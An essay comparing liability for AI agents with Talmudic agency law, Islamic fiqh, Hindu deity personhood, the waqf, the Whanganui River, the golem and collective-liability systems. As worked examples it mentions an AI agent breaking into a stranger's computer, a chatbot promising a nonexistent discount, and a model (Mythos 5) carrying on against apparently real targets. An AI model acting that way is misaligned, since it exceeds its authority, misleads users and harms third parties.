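Comparing AI systems to slaves may cause offence, but it also raises a legal problem, because the slave rules depended on slaves being people. A slave could be blamed, and he could work off a debt, be sold, or pay after he was freed. The law treated him as having a mind when it assigned blame but disregarded his wish to leave. If AI systems have no minds, the rules for tools or oxen fit them better. If they do have minds, the slave rules fit better, but someone would have to justify owning them, and a jurist who applied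 those rules would be using an injustice as a precedent.

Akyüz and Hacak argue that the rules on slaves are worth studying because a slave was both a subject and an object of the law, a combination that is hard to find elsewhere. That makes the rules valuable to historians, but for legislators the discerning child is a less troubling comparison than the slave. Hanafi jurists allowed a guardian to license such a child to trade, mainly so that the child could gain experience, whereas masters licensed slaves for profit. Trying out an AI agent with small sums before trusting it with large ones follows the same logic as licensing the child.

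### Appointment and scope

A free person who agrees to act for someone else is an agent in the ordinary legal sense. In halakhah, an agent can betroth a woman, deliver a divorce, separate tithes or buy goods for the person who appointed him, and his act counts as that person's own. *The Algorithm Ate My Homework*, a Sefaria study sheet, gives the rule as "the legal status of a person's agent is like that of themself". The Talmud derives this rule from the Passover sacrifice. In Exodus, the whole community is commanded to slaughter the lamb, although only one person in each group does so.

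Minors can neither appoint nor serve as agents. For religious acts, the agent must also share the duty he carries out, so a non-Jew cannot separate tithes for a Jew. Rabbis have been more flexible about business. Shneur Zalman Fradkin, a nineteenth-century rabbi of Lublin, held that non-Jews may conduct business for Jews but may not complete religious duties for them. Some authorities treat a hired worker's hand as an extension of his employer's, which makes him less like an independent agent.

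The Talmud also discusses deliveries by animals. A Jew who wants to walk further than usual on the Sabbath can extend the permitted distance by placing food at a distant spot beforehand. If an elephant or a monkey carries the food there, the arrangement is invalid unless the sender watches the animal deliver it and has told a person to receive it. Later rabbis called such carrying an "act of a monkey" and used the idea to allow couriers to deliver bills of divorce to a second, properly qualified agent. Nevins infers that a machine could do the middle part of a task if qualified people begin and complete it. An AI system that sends a contract its user has approved is like the monkey, but this precedent does not cover a system that negotiates and accepts the terms, because that is the work of an agent.

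In fiqh as codified in the Majalla, a child who understands a transaction can act as an agent before coming of age, and the contract's effects fall on the person who appointed him. A functionalist looking for a place for AI in Islamic commercial law might start with this rule, because it requires the agent to have understanding but not full legal capacity.

In both Islamic and Jewish law, an agent who exceeds his instructions generally acts on his own account. The Majalla gives the example of an agent told to buy a house for a stated price. If he pays more, the house is his and the sender owes nothing. If he pays less, the purchase stands, because the lower price benefits the sender. In halakhah, the sender can reject a bad bargain by telling the agent that he was sent to help, not to do harm.

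A user whose AI agent broke into a stranger's computer might try the same defence by saying he never authorised a break-in. The victim could then seek compensation from a human agent, who may have money, but would have nobody to claim against if the agent were an AI. Rules on the scope of an agent's authority decide whether a bargain binds the person the agent acted for, and they are a poor guide to who should compensate a stranger. The airline whose chatbot promised a nonexistent discount could not use this defence even to escape a bargain.

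### No agent for wrongdoing

Agency works differently when someone orders a wrong. In the Mishnah's leading case, a man who sends out a fire with a minor, a mentally incompetent person or a deaf-mute owes nothing in a human court if it does damage, although he is liable under the law of heaven. If he sends it with a competent person, that person pays for the damage.

In Kiddushin 42b, the Talmud asks why someone who sends a competent person to do wrong does not pay, since an agent is like the one who sent him. It answers that "there is no agency for wrongdoing". If the master says one thing and the pupil another, it asks, "to whom does one listen?" According to Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Mem Bet, Part 5*, the master is God, whose law the agent should have obeyed instead of the sender's instructions.

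Even without the rule, the agent could not have blamed his orders. Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia 10a-b* (2016) reports the view of the medieval commentator Tosafot Rid that an intelligent person always answers for what he does. The only open question was whether the sender should answer as well. Maimonides discusses a man who tells another to break someone's dishes and promises that he will not have to pay. In his view, the one who breaks them must still pay for the damage, and the one who gave the order is wicked and a partner in the sin.

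Fiqh has a similar rule. Article 89 of the Majalla attributes an act to the person who does it, not the one who ordered it, unless there was compulsion. The Buddhist monastic code is stricter with the person who gives the order, as its rule on ordered killings shows. Jordan's Civil Code also goes further than the Majalla by allowing a court to make a person pay for harm a subordinate does in the course of his duties, if that person had actual power to supervise and direct him.

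These differences complicate Paul Ohm's suggestion to replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Under the Talmudic rule, this substitution would help the company, at least in court, because a competent employee is responsible for his own acts.

### Two tests for the sender's liability

The sages worked out the limits of the rule that there is no agent for wrongdoing by discussing a courtyard. A thief must pay double if the stolen animal is found in his possession, even if it wandered into his courtyard and he locked it in to steal it. If the courtyard takes possession as his agent, it seems to be an agent for wrongdoing, which contradicts the rule.

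Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b* translates two solutions. Ravina held that the sender escapes liability only if the law also binds the agent. The law does not bind a courtyard, so the courtyard's owner is liable. Rav Samma held that the sender escapes only if the agent could have chosen not to act, and a courtyard has no choice about what people put in it.

The Talmud raises an objection to Ravina. A slave could not pay for a theft, and neither could a married woman, who at the time usually had no money of her own, so perhaps whoever sent them to steal should be liable. The Talmud answers that the law does bind them, and that they must pay if they are later freed or divorced. Ravina's test is therefore whether the agent is subject to the law, regardless of whether the agent can pay.

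The two tests conflict when a priest, who may not marry a divorced woman, sends a Jewish man who is not a priest to betroth one on his behalf. Ravina would hold the priest liable because the prohibition does not bind the agent. Rav Samma would not, because the agent could have refused.

| Who carries out the order | Ravina: does the law bind the agent? | Rav Samma: could the agent refuse? |
|---|---|---|
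| A courtyard | No, so the sender is liable | No, so the sender is liable |
| A competent adult sent to steal | Yes, so the sender escapes | Yes, so the sender escapes |
| An ordinary Jew who betroths a divorcée for a priest | No, so the sender is liable | Yes, so the sender escapes |
| An AI agent told to break into a computer | No, so the sender is liable | Disputed |

If a user orders an AI agent to break into a stranger's system, the user is liable under Ravina's test, because no law imposes duties on the agent. Under Rav Samma's test, the result depends on whether the agent could really have refused. AI models do refuse some requests. If that counts as a choice, the user is not liable and the stranger can claim only against software. Better safety training would then make it easier for users to avoid liability. If refusals are only the product of training, the agent has no more choice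 than the courtyard does, and the user is liable.

Ravina's test is the better one for AI. In Rav Samma's cases, the agent who could refuse was always a competent adult, so exempting the sender still left someone responsible for the act. Later law also supports Ravina. Moses Isserles, whose sixteenth-century glosses adapt the *Shulchan Arukh* for Ashkenazi Jews, limits the sender's exemption to agents whom the law binds. Nevins combines the tests, so that a sender is exempt only if the agent could both resist the order and face the consequences. This gives a sensible result for AI, but he goes too far in calling the two positions compatible, since the Talmud gives cases where they conflict.

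The case of the minor carrying fire is harder to reconcile with Ravina. The law does not bind a minor either, yet the man who sends him owes nothing in court. The Tosafot, medieval commentaries printed beside the Talmud, explain that a minor cannot be an agent. A user could argue that an AI system cannot be one either. Resh Lakish, however, limited the exemption to a man who hands over a coal that the minor then fans into flame; if he hands over something already burning, he pays. Rabbi Yohanan disagreed. On Resh Lakish's view, someone who points a hacking agent at a named target would be liable, like the man who hands over a flame.

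The Tosafot also discuss an agent who does wrong unknowingly. A thief asks a guardian to fetch an ox from a certain house and look after it, and the guardian takes it without knowing that it belongs to someone else. The thief is liable because the guardian, not knowing this, had no more choice than a courtyard has. By this reasoning, a company that gives its model false information cannot avoid liability on the ground that the model was free to refuse. Anthropic's faulty test instructions fit this description, though the comparison is weaker for Mythos 5, which carried on in the replays despite strong hints that its targets were real.

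Neither test applies directly to the original break-in case, because the user asked for something lawful and gave no order to do wrong. The stranger would do better to rely on the rules for keepers, which don't require such an order.

### The Nevins responsum

Nevins's responsum is a sustained attempt to apply these ideas to AI. Opinions that the Conservative law committee approves guide Conservative rabbis, who decide for their own communities, and Orthodox rabbis do not consider them binding. Nevins asks three questions:

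- Are Jews liable under halakhah for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath?
- Should engineers build halakhic principles into cars, medical systems and weapons, and let these machines make life-or-death decisions?
- Could a robot perform a religious duty, or count as a person or a Jew?

Nevins's argument from agency relies on both Ravina and Rav Samma. He argues that a machine has no obligations and no free will, so punishing a car for killing a pedestrian would be as absurd as punishing a courtyard for stealing a goat. The point about obligations still holds, but the point about free will is now weaker, because Nevins assumed that machines could not refuse orders within their operating limits, and current models already refuse some requests. He did imagine, as a future possibility, an assistant that would not take an alcoholic to a liquor store without consulting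 a relative or a doctor.

Nevins has more trouble identifying the sender, who might be the designer, manufacturer, seller or user. He suggests "the person most responsible for this specific action", which mostly restates the question. Posen Library's *Mishnah Bava Kamma* has a more definite rule for fires: if one person brings the flame and another then brings the wood, the one who brings the wood is liable. Applied to AI, this would put liability on the user, who supplies the task after the company has supplied the model. That is reasonable if the user asked for a break-in, but harsh if the user asked for something harmless and could not have known how the model would do it.

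Nevins compares asking a smart machine to work on the Sabbath to asking a non-Jew to do so, which the rabbis forbade but the Torah did not. Illness, human dignity or the needs of a religious duty can override this rabbinic ban, so a driverless car could take a frail person a short distance. In his view, the Torah still forbids typing the instruction, because typing is a form of writing. People may arrange such services before the Sabbath as long as they do not disturb its restfulness.

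Nevins rules that only humans have the right and the responsibility to make life-and-death decisions. He would let weapons intercept missiles on their own but not attack people without human direction. He proposes that a car should first try to keep everyone out of danger, then avoid death or serious injury even if that means damaging property, and, if someone's life must be at risk, protect its own occupants. The last step draws on Rabbi Akiva's ruling that if two travellers in the desert have only enough water for one, its owner may drink it. These priorities are hard to reconcile with leaving life-and-death decisions to humans. Nevins makes an exception when waiting for a human would endanger life, but in a crash waiting always would. The best defence of his position is that people make the decision in advance when they program the car.

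Nevins allows a robot to bring a prayer book to someone who cannot walk, much as the elephant carried the food, but says a Jew must perform the ritual itself. He denies that machines are persons, let alone Jews, because they cannot feel responsible, afraid or grateful. He finds support in the earlier ruling that a golem cannot count towards a prayer quorum.

None of the three rulings settles who compensates the victim of an accident. Nevins quotes a warning about this from Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein, an Orthodox scholar who died in 2015. Rabbis had used the independence of advanced systems, and the delay between a person's act and its result, to ease the Sabbath laws. Lichtenstein feared that the same reasoning would excuse damage, so that a clever thief could commit a perfect robbery indirectly and owe nothing. He urged the leading rabbis to use their authority to prevent this. Rabbi Rimon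 relies on property law instead of agency, which at least gives the victim's family an owner to sue.

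## Legal persons without minds: deities, endowments and rivers

Rabbi Rimon's approach works as long as the victim can find the machine's owner and the owner can pay. Some writers would also let the victim sue the machine itself. The machine would then be a legal person, which is anything that can own property, sue and be sued under the law, whether or not it has a mind. Companies are the most familiar example, but they are run by and for people. Hindu, Islamic and Māori traditions offer stranger cases, in which the owner or litigant is a temple image, a charitable endowment or a river.

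### The deity and its manager

In 1917 two brothers in Calcutta disagreed about where the family god should live. Their grandfather, Mutty Lal Mullick, had consecrated the image in his house, and his three grandsons took yearly turns running its worship. Pramatha, the second grandson, wanted to move it to his own house for his year, as he had done before. Pradyumna objected that their father's 1888 deed gave the god a building and forbade anyone to remove it unless the family provided another building worth at least as much. A lawyer in the case argued that the images had simply been the father's property and, when pressed, said that the father could have thrown them into the river.

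The dispute reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, Lord Shaw (1925) called the idol a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. A manager, the *shebait*, looks after the idol and its property with the powers of someone managing an estate for an infant heir. An infant can own land but cannot sign a lease, so an adult signs instead and must act in the infant's interest. Shaw therefore rejected the argument about the river, since the father had given a building to the god and had no power to dispose of the god itself. Where the idol should live depended on "the will of the idol", as expressed by its manager, as long as the worship stayed reverent and the family could take part.

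Shaw then noticed that nobody in the case represented the idol alone, since each brother was defending his own rights. He sent the case back to Calcutta so that the court could appoint a disinterested "next friend", someone who conducts a lawsuit for a party who cannot. He also wanted the women of the family to join the case, because they worshipped the god but could not manage its affairs.

India's Supreme Court applied this doctrine, and limited it, in a dispute over 1,500 square yards of land in Ayodhya. Many Hindus believe that the god Ram was born there, and a mosque stood on the site until a crowd destroyed it in 1992. The plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits included the deity and the birthplace itself. In *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs v. Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), five judges accepted the deity as a legal person, which no party disputed, but refused to accept the land as one. Treating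 the land as a person would have defeated every rival claim to own it because of what worshippers believed. The judges warned against turning legal personality into a "Trojan horse", according to Prakash's report in the Tribune. They decided the case on evidence of who had possessed and used the site. The Hindu side won the land, and the judges ordered the authorities to give the Muslim side five acres elsewhere in the city.

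The judges saw legal personality as a practical device. In their view an object "cannot express any will", but it can represent the interests of people, and it should have only the rights it needs for that purpose. This view is more persuasive than Shaw's appeal to the idol's will, because in practice whichever brother had his turn decided what the idol willed.

Indian courts also supervise the manager. A manager who claims the deity's land as his own becomes a trespasser, and if he acts against the deity's interests, a worshipper can sue on its behalf. The court must examine the worshipper's good faith if anyone questions it. *Surendra Singh S/O Khuman Singh Vs. Sagarbai W/O Ramlal and Others* (Sharma, 2019), a Madhya Pradesh High Court judgment, describes a deity as a perpetual minor and treats a manager's sale of its property as void.

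A deity owns whatever devotees have given it. The Mullick family's god, for example, received an endowment worth about 100,000 rupees from the founder's widow. A lender can claim against such property if the manager borrowed for a real need of the worship, but otherwise has to pursue the manager. Neither the Mullick case nor the Ayodhya case involved a stranger injured by a temple. The doctrine mainly protects the deity's gifts against relatives and managers, so it shows more about how a mindless thing can own property than about how it can compensate a victim.

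### The waqf

A Muslim creates an endowment, or *waqf*, by giving up property, such as a shop, so that its income permanently supports a purpose, such as a school. Nobody may then sell the shop, give it away or inherit it. A manager collects the rent, pays for repairs and passes the rest to the school, and a judge can remove him for misconduct. The classical schools disagree about who owns the shop. Maliki jurists leave the ownership with the founder, many Hanafi and Shafi'i jurists hold that it passes to God, and Hanbali jurists usually give it to the beneficiaries.

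Classical jurists did not call the waqf, or Islamic endowment, a person, but they treated it much like one in some of their rules. With a judge's permission, the manager could borrow for repairs and repay the loan out of future rent, and his successor took over the debt as manager without owing it personally. In the twentieth century the Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa and others inferred that an institution can have a *dhimma*, or account of rights and debts, as a person does. The Pakistani jurist Muhammad Taqi Usmani adds the example of a man who dies owing more than he owned. His creditors share what he left and his heirs owe nothing, so the debts belong to the estate alone. Critics reply that classical jurists gave a dhimma only to human beings. Legislators have mostly sided with al-Zarqa, and Egypt's civil code of 1948 lists the waqf among legal persons.

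One of the jurists' more concrete objections to holding AI liable is that a machine has no dhimma, the legal capacity to hold rights and obligations. The modern view of the waqf, or Islamic endowment, weakens this objection, because many jurists now give a waqf a dhimma even though it has no reason, will or soul. But a waqf owns property from its first day, and its founder has fixed what that property is for, so a judge can tell whether the manager is doing his job. The waqf pays its proper debts from its income, because the endowed property itself is not for sale, while a manager who is careless or exceeds his powers pays for the loss himself.

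### The Whanganui River

The Māori of the Whanganui River, on New Zealand's North Island, regard the river as an ancestor. After more than a century of dispute between them and the Crown, the New Zealand Parliament passed the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which made the river a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. The Act includes their saying "I am the River and the River is me". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mainly at Google DeepMind, explains the Māori idea as a relationship of mutual duty, in which the river has made the people who they are and they owe it care in return.

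Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua and speak for the river. The *iwi* (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both for three years. Once appointed, they represent neither the Crown nor the iwi, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. Their first practical tasks were modest, such as the removal of some power lines that crossed the river and a change to the plans for a cycle bridge, both mentioned in the NZ Herald.

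The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and its representatives may not sell or mortgage them. It does not own its water or fish. Private property rights and existing permits continue, and nobody needs the representatives' consent to take water, although they may have a say when someone applies for a new permit. Reynecke calls the arrangement "instrumentally hollow" and argues that legal personality allowed the Crown to sidestep Māori claims to power and sovereignty. The criticism is fair with regard to control of the water, but officials who make decisions affecting the river under many other statutes must now take its status into account and explain in writing how they did so.

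In principle the river can owe compensation like any other legal person, and Te Pou Tupua must meet its debts. The two office-holders are not personally liable if they acted in good faith. The Crown kept its existing liabilities for old pollution and old structures on the riverbed. If Te Pou Tupua cannot afford a liability that comes with the land, it must notify two ministers and the trustees of the main iwi, who may choose to help. There is also a fund of 30 million New Zealand dollars, according to Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act*, but it is meant for the river's health, and Te Pou Tupua must distribute the Crown's contribution among competing applicants rather than keep it in reserve for victims. Someone who suffers a loss can therefore sue but may not be paid.

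### The argument for making AI a legal person

These precedents support a short argument.

1. A thing does not need a mind to be a legal person.
2. If an AI system were a legal person, its victims would have someone to sue.
3. So legislators may make AI systems legal persons.

Legal personality does not require a mind, as deities, endowments and rivers show, and the Ayodhya judges saw no theoretical limit on what can be a legal person. Granting personality to an AI system would therefore not show that the system has a mind or make it appropriate to blame the system. At most, it could help with compensation. A human being still makes the decisions for every one of these legal persons, so the examples do not show that minds are unnecessary altogether.

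The second premise is true only in a limited sense, because a defendant is useful to a victim only if it is liable and can pay. Under the Mishnah, if an ox that belongs to the Temple rather than to an ordinary human owner gores a private person's ox, nobody owes anything, because the verse in Exodus is about the ox of a "neighbour" and the Temple is not one.

In most cases, victims already have someone to sue, such as the taxi company in the taxi case or the company that ran the agent in the break-in case. Leibo and colleagues describe a case in which there is nobody to sue. A man sets up an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. He dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm. They compare the agent to a ship. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant have the ship itself arrested in port. If no owner comes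 forward, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

The comparison with ships is the best case for AI personality, but it has two weak points. First, a ship is valuable and sits in a harbour, while a copy of a program is worth little and may be running in several countries, so the agent's money is the only thing worth seizing. Second, seizing that money may not require the agent to be a person. The Ayodhya judges describe two theories of why courts can arrest ships. In one, the ship is a legal person that commits wrongs. In the other, the arrest is only a way to force the owner to appear and to hold something valuable as security. Under the second theory, a legislature could let courts freeze an ownerless agent's account without calling the agent a person.

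Leibo and colleagues see legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can take apart. An agent could be open to sanctions without having a right to vote, for example. They distinguish a ship's personality, which is a way to hold the ship to obligations, from a river's, which obliges people to look after the river. They can imagine a future AI with personality like the river's, such as one trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages, which her descendants consult for so long that they come to regard it as an ancestor. Most proposals for AI personality are about liability, however, so the ship is a stronger precedent for them than deities or rivers.

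### A guardian, a purpose and assets

The main objection to the argument's conclusion is that each of these precedents comes with things that an AI agent lacks.

| Legal person | Who acts for it | Purpose | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu deity | A manager, or a next friend if the manager fails | Worship | Gifts from devotees |
| Waqf | A manager whom a judge can remove | The founder's charity | The endowed property and its income |
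| Whanganui River | Two people appointed by the iwi and the Crown | The river's health | Parts of the riverbed, and a fund |
| Ship under arrest | Its owner, if one appears | Security for claims | The ship |
| AI agent | Nobody, unless a law names someone | Whatever its user asks for | None, unless a law requires some |

A legislature could fill the last row by requiring each agent to have a registered human representative, a defined line of work and an insurance policy. The Mullick case suggests that the company which built the agent should not choose the representative, because the company's interests might conflict with those of the agent's victims. Legislators should also be slow to copy the immunity that the river's representatives have for acts in good faith. It is reasonable for two people who look after a river, but would be too generous for the managers of an AI company.

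Makers might also use legal personhood to limit their own liability. A company could make each of its AI agents a legal person with a small bank account, then argue that victims can claim only against that account. Landowners have used religious legal persons to similar effect. A family in the Indian state of Bihar, where a statute capped how much land one person could hold, had given land to two deities in separate temples. In 1999, India's Supreme Court ruled that each deity was entitled to its own allowance. A company could create additional legal persons far more easily, because copying an agent takes much less work than building a second temple.

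Courts can resist such schemes. LiveLaw reports a case in which the Allahabad High Court found that nobody had installed the idol named in a deed, so no legal person had come into existence and the supposed endowment was a private gift. Judges also sometimes hold shareholders liable when they have misused a company's separate personality. But a victim would have to pay for that litigation and might lose.

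The objection to capping strangers' claims against a trading slave applies here too. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted limited-liability companies in 1992 on the grounds that people who deal with such a company know about the limit in advance. That reasoning doesn't cover a pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, who had no such notice.

The obvious remedy is to keep the humans liable as well. *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence* (Farajpour, Mahmoudi Moghadam and colleagues, 2026), which compares Iranian and European Union law, proposes a "limited legal personality" combined with clear rules on the liability of the producer, the operator and the supervising body. This would protect victims, but personality would add little, because a victim who can hold the producer and operator liable does not need to sue the machine. If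 they are not liable, the victim is probably worse off. Personality would be useful mainly for ownerless agents, or as a convenient way to hold insurance money, though an ordinary company or trust can already hold that money.

### Resolution 258

The Academy has not yet taken a position on AI personality. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adopted at the Doha session in May 2025, its council ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

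- The purpose, use, funding and results must be lawful.
- AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
- It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
- It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
- Those who use it must be honest and transparent and keep proper documentation.

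None of the conditions determines who pays when AI does harm. The council also recommended further symposiums on AI and a study of whether Islamic law permits giving it legal personality. Recommending a study was cautious, given how few of the Doha papers left room for a limited status. The council may have seen that capacity and personality are separate questions. Jurists allow a waqf to own property, such as a shop, even though it, like AI, is not answerable before God.

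No such study seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy (2026) has announced that it is preparing about 140 papers for its next session, in Putrajaya, Malaysia, and the study would fit naturally there. It would have to determine whether the modern argument about the waqf extends to a thing that has neither an endowment nor a charitable purpose.

### The golem

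Jewish writers on AI personality usually start from the golem, an artificial man. Rabbi Zeira returned one to dust, and Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi later excluded golems from the prayer quorum. Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell (2020), in *From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague*, cite the scholar Byron Sherwin, who interprets Ashkenazi's ruling as a denial that artificial beings can be legal persons. This interpretation reads too much into the ruling because, as Goltz and colleagues mention, the quorum traditionally excluded women and children too, and halakhah lets both own property.

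Grossman (2024), in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, thinks Ashkenazi's analysis, if anything, assumes the golem was human and possibly even Jewish. Most of the other rabbis Grossman discusses ranked it lower. The sixteenth-century mystic Moses Cordovero allowed it life but no soul. Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, compared it to a dog that has learned to run errands by following gestures. The Chazon Ish thought it had none of the rights of a Jew and probably none of the rights of a human being. Gershon Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, however, held that a perfectly righteous person could make a complete human being, but that Rava, who made this golem, was not quite righteous enough.

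Several of these opinions depend on the golem's silence. Samuel Eidels, a leading Talmud commentator of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, thought the golem could not speak because Rava could not give it the higher kind of soul. A chatbot would pass a test of speech, so a rabbi who wants to exclude it needs a different reason. He could follow Cordovero and deny that any human can bring a soul down into a body, or he could develop Emden's point and argue that the chatbot, like the dog, responds to language without understanding it.

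These rabbis asked what kind of being a golem is and whether a person may destroy it, while the judges in India asked whether treating an idol as a person would be useful. A rabbi could agree with Cordovero that a golem has no soul and still let it hold an insurance policy. The rabbinic discussion of golems is therefore a better source on the moral status of AI than on its legal personality.

Goltz and colleagues, by contrast, argue for keeping ultimate moral responsibility with human beings on grounds that don't depend on what the machine is. They start from the Genesis story in which Adam and Eve eat from the tree of knowledge of good and evil. They infer that moral knowledge brings a duty to use it for the good of others, which is often difficult and may require sacrifice. In their view, people become fully responsible by making such choices. People who treat a robot as a moral person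 can leave the choice and the blame to it, which weakens their own sense of responsibility. Goltz and colleagues would therefore leave legal control of AI systems with existing legal persons, including companies.

This is partly a prediction about human character, and they support it with religious texts rather than evidence of how people behave. It also applies to companies, since an employee can already blame "the company" for his own decision, yet they accept leaving companies in legal control. The argument is strongest against a law that would make the machine liable instead of anyone else, and much weaker against one that would make it liable while everyone else remains liable too. In Genesis, Adam blames Eve and Eve blames the serpent, but God punishes all three.

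## Groups that answer for their members

A victim cannot get compensation from a legal person or a human being who has no money. Many traditions deal with this by making others pay, such as the offender's relatives or neighbours, or the nearest town. Some do the same when nobody knows who caused the harm.

### The kin who pay blood money

In fiqh, a killing by mistake creates a debt of *diya*, or blood money, to the victim's family. Classical jurists set it at a hundred camels for a free Muslim man and half that for a woman. The killer's *'aqila*, mainly his male relatives on his father's side, pay the debt over three years, so it does not fall on him alone. Jurists trace the rule to a quarrel between two women of the Hudhayl tribe. One threw a stone that killed the other, and the Prophet made the thrower's paternal relatives pay.

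Hanafi jurists capped each relative's share at four dirhams in total. They valued the full diya at 10,000 dirhams, so raising it took at least 2,500 men. If the clan was too small, the most closely related clan contributed, and if the killer had no 'aqila, the public treasury paid. The Hanafis also let soldiers on the same payroll serve as one another's 'aqila, following a decision of the caliph Umar. They reasoned that a careless man draws confidence from the people who back him, and that those people should have watched him.

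The 'aqila pays for deaths and serious injuries but not for damaged property, so it would not help the stranger in the break-in case. It also owes nothing for a deliberate killing. Nor does it pay when the killer's confession is the only evidence, because otherwise a man could put his relatives in debt just by confessing.

The taxi case is closer to the rule. Hanafi jurists also applied it to indirect causes, as when a man digs a well in the public road and somebody falls in. A taxi company has no clan, but in 2005 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted that cooperative insurance, professional associations or employees' funds can pay where clans no longer do. Iran's penal code of 2013 keeps the 'aqila. Iran also has a fund that compensates people injured on the road by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and it tops up the blood money for women to the amount due for men.

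### When nobody knows who did it

If someone is found dead and the killer is unknown, Muslim jurists turn to a group oath called the *qasama*. In the Hanafi version, the victim's heir chooses fifty men from the quarter where the body lay. Each swears that he did not kill the victim and does not know who did. The oath clears the residents of murder, but they still have to pay the blood money. If the body lay between two villages, the nearer one is responsible, and if it lay in the main street, the treasury pays.

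In the other three Sunni schools, the victim's relatives swear the fifty oaths against a suspect already implicated by strong circumstantial evidence. All the schools cite the case of Abdullah ibn Sahl, a Muslim found dead in the Jewish settlement of Khaybar. His relatives would not swear because they had not seen the killing, and they would not trust the oaths of the people of Khaybar. The Prophet settled the matter by providing a hundred camels himself.

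In Deuteronomy 21, when a murdered person is found in open country, the elders measure the distance to the surrounding towns. The elders of the nearest town take a heifer that has never worked to an uncultivated valley and break its neck. They wash their hands over it, declare that they neither shed the blood nor saw it shed, and ask God not to hold the people guilty. The rite compensates nobody, whereas Hammurabi's laws made the city and its governor pay a mina of silver to the family of someone killed in a robbery if the robber escaped.

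The elders must deny the killing, though nobody suspects them of it. The Mishnah explains their denial as a declaration that they did not send the traveller away without food or let him leave without an escort. If the murderer is found later, a court still tries him.

These rules could be adapted to a break-in by an AI agent that nobody can trace. A court could require every company whose model might have done it to search its records and state under oath what it found. As in the Mishnah, the statement would also cover the company's precautions. If the searches turned up nothing, the companies could compensate the victim together, as the residents of the quarter do. This is reasonable for companies that run models on their own servers and keep logs. It is much harsher on a developer who has published a model for anyone to download and cannot see how people use it.

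### Mutual responsibility in China

Chinese officials used groups mainly to detect and deter crime, and gave little thought to compensation. In the fourth century BCE, the minister Shang Yang organised the households of the state of Qin into groups of five and ten, whose members had to denounce one another's crimes or face severe punishment. The Tang Code had a milder version. Neighbours in a five-family group who knew about a crime and did not report it received a year of penal servitude if the crime was capital, and seventy blows if it carried only penal servitude. Neighbours who had not known about the crime were not punished, nor were households consisting only of women and boys of fifteen or under.

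For most offences, the Tang Code punished only the people involved. Someone who set a spring-loaded spear or dug a pit that killed a passer-by answered for it alone, with a lighter sentence if he had put up a warning sign. The main exception was rebellion, for which the state executed the rebel, his father and his sons of sixteen or over, and enslaved or exiled most of his other close relatives, whether or not they knew of the plot. Mencius had praised an ancient king for sparing the wives and children of criminals, but the punishment of relatives lasted until 1905.

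The rule on neighbours could be useful for AI. A legislature might penalise a company that learns that a business partner's model is dangerous and keeps quiet. Penalising only companies that knew of the danger makes the rule fairer, but it also gives them a reason not to investigate.

### Degrees of participation among the Ifugao

The Ifugao, who farm rice terraces in the mountains of northern Luzon in the Philippines, had no courts or written law in the early twentieth century. An injured person's family demanded a fine from the offender's family through a go-between, who could persuade and threaten but not give orders. Relatives shared an offender's liability for crimes, debts and civil injuries according to how closely they were related to him. In a serious case, the avengers might kill a relative instead of the offender, but not a cousin if the offender had a brother or sister.

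Ifugao law also ranked everyone who took part in a killing. All of them faced the same penalty, but avengers went after the highest-ranked first and often pursued no one else. The ranking is easy to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a computer on a user's orders.

| Rank | In an Ifugao killing | In an ordered break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person who planned it, even if he stayed at home | The user |
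| Thrower | The person whose spear struck the victim | The AI agent |
| Companion | Anyone who went along or supplied something the plan needed | Perhaps the company that supplied the agent |
| Informer | Anyone who knowingly told the attackers where to find the victim | Someone who supplied the target's address |

Putting the user first avoids the difficulty in the Talmud, where a sender may escape liability because his agent could have refused. The company's position is less clear, because an Ifugao companion normally knew the expedition's purpose, while a company that sells a general-purpose agent usually does not know what each customer wants. Another Ifugao rule may fit the company better. If a man's neighbour speared his departing guest, the host had to collect a fine from the neighbour to prove his own innocence. If he failed, he risked being treated as an accomplice. By analogy, a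 company that discovers a customer's crime should have to act against the customer to clear itself.

The rules on accidents depended on intention and care:

- A man owed nothing if he was neither careless nor meant any harm. In one case, a bush knife flew out of someone's hand and put out another man's eye, and nobody demanded payment.
- If a man was throwing spears at a target and killed a child who ran in front of it, he owed between a third and two thirds of the full fine for homicide, depending on how careless he had been.
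- A man who killed a companion in the dark, believing him to be an enemy, owed the full fine unless they were related. For a wealthy victim this came to 975 pesos in one typical reckoning, or about the price of twelve water buffalo.

People who gave certain great feasts were liable even when they were not at fault. A rich man named Malingan once gathered his relatives and friends to carry a ceremonial bench weighing nearly a ton across a river, and two of them drowned in the current. Malingan and the priest who had performed the protective rites had to pay the homicide fine, on the theory that nobody would have died if Malingan had not given the feast. A driverless taxi company similarly starts a large and risky undertaking for its own benefit, so the same rule would give the pedestrian's family a claim even if the company had been careful.

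The owner of an animal that caused damage usually got a warning first. If a pig got into a rice field, the farmer returned it and asked the owner to tie it up, and claimed for the damage only if the pig came back. Someone bitten by a dog could kill it or demand payment from its owner.

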